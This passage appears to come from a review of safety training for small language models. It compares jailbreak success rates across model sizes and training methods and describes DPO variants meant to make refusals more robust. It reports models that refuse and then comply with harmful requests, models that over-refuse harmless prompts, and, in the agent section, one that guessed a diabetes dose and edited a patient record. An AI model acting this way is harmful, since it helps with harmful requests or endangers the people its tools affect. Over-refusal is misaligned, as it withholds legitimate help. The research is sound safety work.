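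Comparisons across families can't separate the effect of size from that of training, since families differ in both. Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 3B are similar in size, and their average success rates were 33% and 39%. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, while Meta used 9 trillion for Llama. Wang and colleagues suspect that Microsoft's carefully selected text made up for the smaller quantity, but differences in architecture or safety training could also explain the result.

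Comparisons within a family are better but still imperfect, because developers seldom disclose everything they changed between sizes. The StableLM result shows that the 12-billion-parameter model is safer against direct requests, but a 1.6-billion-parameter model might be as safe with better training.

### What training explains

The most useful comparisons are between models of the same size. MiniCPM's developers released a 2-billion-parameter model in two versions, one after SFT and one after a further DPO stage. The SFT version fulfilled 18.6% of the direct requests and the DPO version 45.7%. The average attack success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.5%. For H2O-Danube 1.8B, the average rose from 53.3% to 62.7%, although the rate for direct requests hardly changed.

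Some of the DPO models began with a refusal but then complied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and had too few safety examples. Researchers later found the same pattern in Ai2's data.

Wang and colleagues also compared three 1.5-billion-parameter models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. DeepSeek's own version had an average attack success rate of 28.9%. The other two, whose training data included reasoning about safety, had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%. This is strong evidence that a very small model can learn to resist many jailbreaks. But they measured only the harmfulness and quality of the responses, so these models might also refuse many harmless requests.

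Compressing Qwen2.5 models by storing their weights in fewer bits lowered their attack success rates slightly, by up to 15.9%, although other studies have found that compression damages safety. Wang and colleagues propose that compression filters out noise that jailbreaks exploit. The compressed models may also have become slightly worse at following complicated prompts, which would lower the rate without making them safer.

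Deployers can add protections after training, with mixed results. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, cut attack success rates roughly in half for most attack methods but by only 2% for one. A safety reminder in the prompt helped models that were already fairly safe but did little for the less safe ones.

### Newer models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models of all sizes, including several small models from 2026, in nine areas. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The last column combines four over-refusal tests, including XSTest.

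| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Other safety tests | Answering harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 54.5 | 94.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 62.8 | 96.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 98.6 | 85.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 98.8 | 86.6 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.6 | 97.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 52.9 | 98.1 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.2 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 49.7 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
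| Llama 3.2, 1B | 67.6 | 97.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 58.3 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 56.8 | 99.0 | 86.3 |

Scores averaged over all nine areas rose steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then leveled off. Deniz and colleagues conclude that a model needs roughly that size to learn complex safety behavior, and that training matters more above that size. However, the average also includes factual accuracy and secure programming, which depend heavily on general ability. On jailbreaks alone, Gemma 3 barely improved between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 again did worse at 3 billion than at 1 billion.

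Qwen3.5 is the exception, with a jump of 36 points between 2 and 4 billion parameters, while its score on the other safety tests fell by 11 points. These sudden, opposite changes look more like the result of different training or settings than of size, although Deniz and colleagues treat the models in this family as sharing the same post-training.

A score near 99 may also not carry over to new attacks. The jailbreak tests are public, and models scored an average of 47 points lower on their worst category of jailbreak than on their best.

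The newest Gemma models answered fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. Gemma 4 E4B scored 72.3, compared with 90.0 for Gemma 3 4B, and was only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. Newer models therefore don't necessarily balance helpfulness and safety better than older ones.

Across all the models, those that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, but the correlation was only −0.39, so one score accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found practically no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 models, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. One of the 21 refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

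Deniz and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 55.4 to 43.9, and the score on the other safety tests fell from 96.6 to 73.4. The two models have the same architecture and size, so the later training must have caused the drops.

### Uneven learning from the two responses

Safety training often works well on requests like those in the training data and less well on others. Wang and colleagues trained three of the weaker models against one jailbreak method, and the average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, but the rate for multi-turn attacks hardly changed. Three studies from 2026 propose explanations and remedies for similar weaknesses in DPO.

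Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, suspect that a model often understands one response in a pair much better than the other. They measure this understanding with mutual information:

$$I(x, y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

$H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about each token of a response when it isn't given the prompt, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the same average when it is. The larger the difference, the more closely the model connects the response to the prompt.

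One study measured the gap between the two responses in each of 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them with harmful prompts. It split the pairs at the median gap and ran DPO separately on each half. The large-gap pairs produced a larger reward margin during training, but the resulting models were less safe. For Mistral 7B, training on the small-gap half gave safety scores that were 1.3 points higher on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

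Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models memorized the responses they understood best instead of learning what made one response better than the other. But the differences are small, and pairs with a large gap may also differ in length or topic.

Their remedy, B-DPO, keeps all the pairs but weights the two responses differently. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the margin becomes:

$$m = \beta \, \big[ \lambda_w \Delta(y_w) - \lambda_l \Delta(y_l) \big]$$

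$$\lambda_w = \frac{2 I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2 I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

- $I_w$ and $I_l$ are the mutual information of the chosen and the rejected response.
- $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and Zhao and colleagues use 1.5.

The two weights always add up to 2. If the mutual information of a refusal is twice that of the harmful answer, the refusal gets a weight of 0.52 and the harmful answer 1.48. Training then focuses on making the harmful answer less likely, because the model has already learned the refusal well. Another factor keeps each pair's overall influence on training the same as in ordinary DPO.

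The results for three models with 7 billion parameters are shares of safe responses:

| Model and test | Before training | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, StrongREJECT | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Mistral, StrongREJECT | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Vicuna, StrongREJECT | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2, one jailbreak method | 97.4% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Mistral, one jailbreak method | 77.0% | 65.3% | 81.8% |
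| Vicuna, one jailbreak method | 75.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

Ordinary DPO made Mistral much safer on direct requests but less safe under this jailbreak, and B-DPO avoided that drop in safety. But Zhao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by comparing results on StrongREJECT, which favors their method on that test. They also used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so part of B-DPO's gain might come from refusing more often in general.

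### The order of the training examples

DPO normally presents its pairs in random order. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, instead begin with pairs that the model finds easy. Their method, Staged-Competence, has four steps:

1. The untrained model answers each prompt.
2. An embedding model measures how similar this answer is to the chosen and to the rejected response. The difference between the two similarities gives the pair's score.
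3. The researchers sort the pairs by score and divide them into three stages, from easy to hard. Within each stage, harder pairs also become available only gradually.
4. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next one.

For example, if the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the refusal and 0.3 to the harmful response, the score is 0.5 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are 0.2 and 0.7, the score is −0.5 and the pair comes late in training.

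The researchers first filtered pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the HH dataset, keeping only those in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. It judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in the HH dataset safe. Most of the HH dataset concerns helpfulness, where both responses are normally safe, so the HH figure isn't necessarily a fault. But it does mean that a developer can't use its pairs as safety data without checking them.

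The main experiment used versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B with their built-in refusals removed. On three sets of harmful prompts unlike the training data, the average share of harmful responses was 23.5% after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. The average attack success rate over five jailbreak methods fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero.

The benefit was greatest for harms that the training data rarely covered. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, but harmful responses in that category fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. This would be useful to developers who train on public datasets such as BeaverTails, which has no category for malicious code.

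Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ordinary DPO mostly affects the first few words of a response, so an attack that gets past the opening refusal meets little further resistance. Staged-Competence made harmful text much less likely later in the response too.

They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same data. Staged-Competence reduced the rate of harmful responses by 1.6 percentage points in the smallest model, 13 in the middle one and 29 in the largest. The smallest model gained little because ordinary DPO had already made it fairly safe, while the larger models were still much more harmful after ordinary DPO.

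This is a better test of size than comparing finished models from different companies, because the preference data and method were the same. Its result is the opposite of the StableLM result and of Meta's finding that an 8-billion-parameter model needs a larger share of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter one. But Kumar and colleagues ran the test only once for each size, and removing the original refusals may have worked better in some models than in others.

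The gain was also small for models that still had their built-in refusals, because they already gave few harmful responses. Most developers who adapt a finished model start with one of this kind.

### Spreading refusals across the network

Further fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data is harmless, as Plaut (2026) notes in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. One reason may be that refusals depend on a few thousand neurons, which also makes them easy to delete. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko try to spread refusals more widely. Their training works as follows:

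1. They rank the neurons on which the model's refusals depend.
2. They switch off the most important ones and train the rest of the model with DPO, so that it has to learn to refuse without them.
3. At regular intervals, they switch off the next most important neurons and continue training.
4. At the end, they switch all the neurons back on. The model then has its original safety neurons as well as the newly trained ones.

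The training data consisted of 1,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 1,000 ordinary or harmless examples. In the results below, the harm score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better in every column:

| Model | Harm score after deletion of safety neurons | Disguised harmful requests fulfilled | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
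| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |

Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered Gemma's harm score only to 0.52, so switching off the neurons made a real difference. Switching them all off at once gave a score of 0.38, which was worse than switching them off gradually. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't make these comparisons for disguised requests, so ordinary DPO may account for much of the improvement there. The low over-refusal rates are also weaker evidence because the training data included 150 of XSTest's safe prompts and the test used the other 100.

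The study also excluded fine-tuning attacks. Spreading refusals across more neurons might help them survive further training, but no one has tested this for the study's method.

### When safety training persists

Plaut found that training agents for helpfulness mostly didn't undo their safety training, despite expecting that it would. Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi-4 on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

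In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. The original Qwen2.5 guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it left the record unchanged and asked the user to confirm the new dose.

All four models scored poorly on safety at the start, although their developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. Plaut first ran DPO on pairs that favored safer attempts, then on pairs that favored more helpful ones, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

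$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}$$

$S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, if the first two scores were 2.5 and 1.5, a score of 2.34 after both would give a persistence of 0.84. The actual average persistence was also 0.84, meaning that 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.64 to just over 1.

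When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both goals at once.

These results seem to contradict those from Ai2's models, in which DPO weakened refusals, but the experiments define safety differently. A chat model has to refuse harmful requests, so being safe means not doing what the user asked. Most ToolEmu tasks are legitimate, and the safest response is usually to check something or ask a question first, which is compatible with being helpful. Among the attempts Plaut used for training, safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated.

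How Plaut selected pairs probably matters too. An agent that asks before acting typically scores 2 for helpfulness, and one that acts recklessly but finishes the task scores 3. The training used only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points, so the helpfulness data would rarely have favored reckless action over asking first. In Ai2's data, by contrast, pairs could favor a full answer to a harmful request over a refusal.

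The amount of training also differs. Plaut drew all the pairs for a run from 72 tasks and trained only small added matrices (LoRA), while Ai2 used more than 270,000 pairs for its 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The penalty that keeps a model near its reference probably doesn't explain why the safety gains survived helpfulness training, because it was equally strong during the safety training, which changed the models far more. But Plaut can't rule out that the gains survived because the helpfulness training was ineffective.
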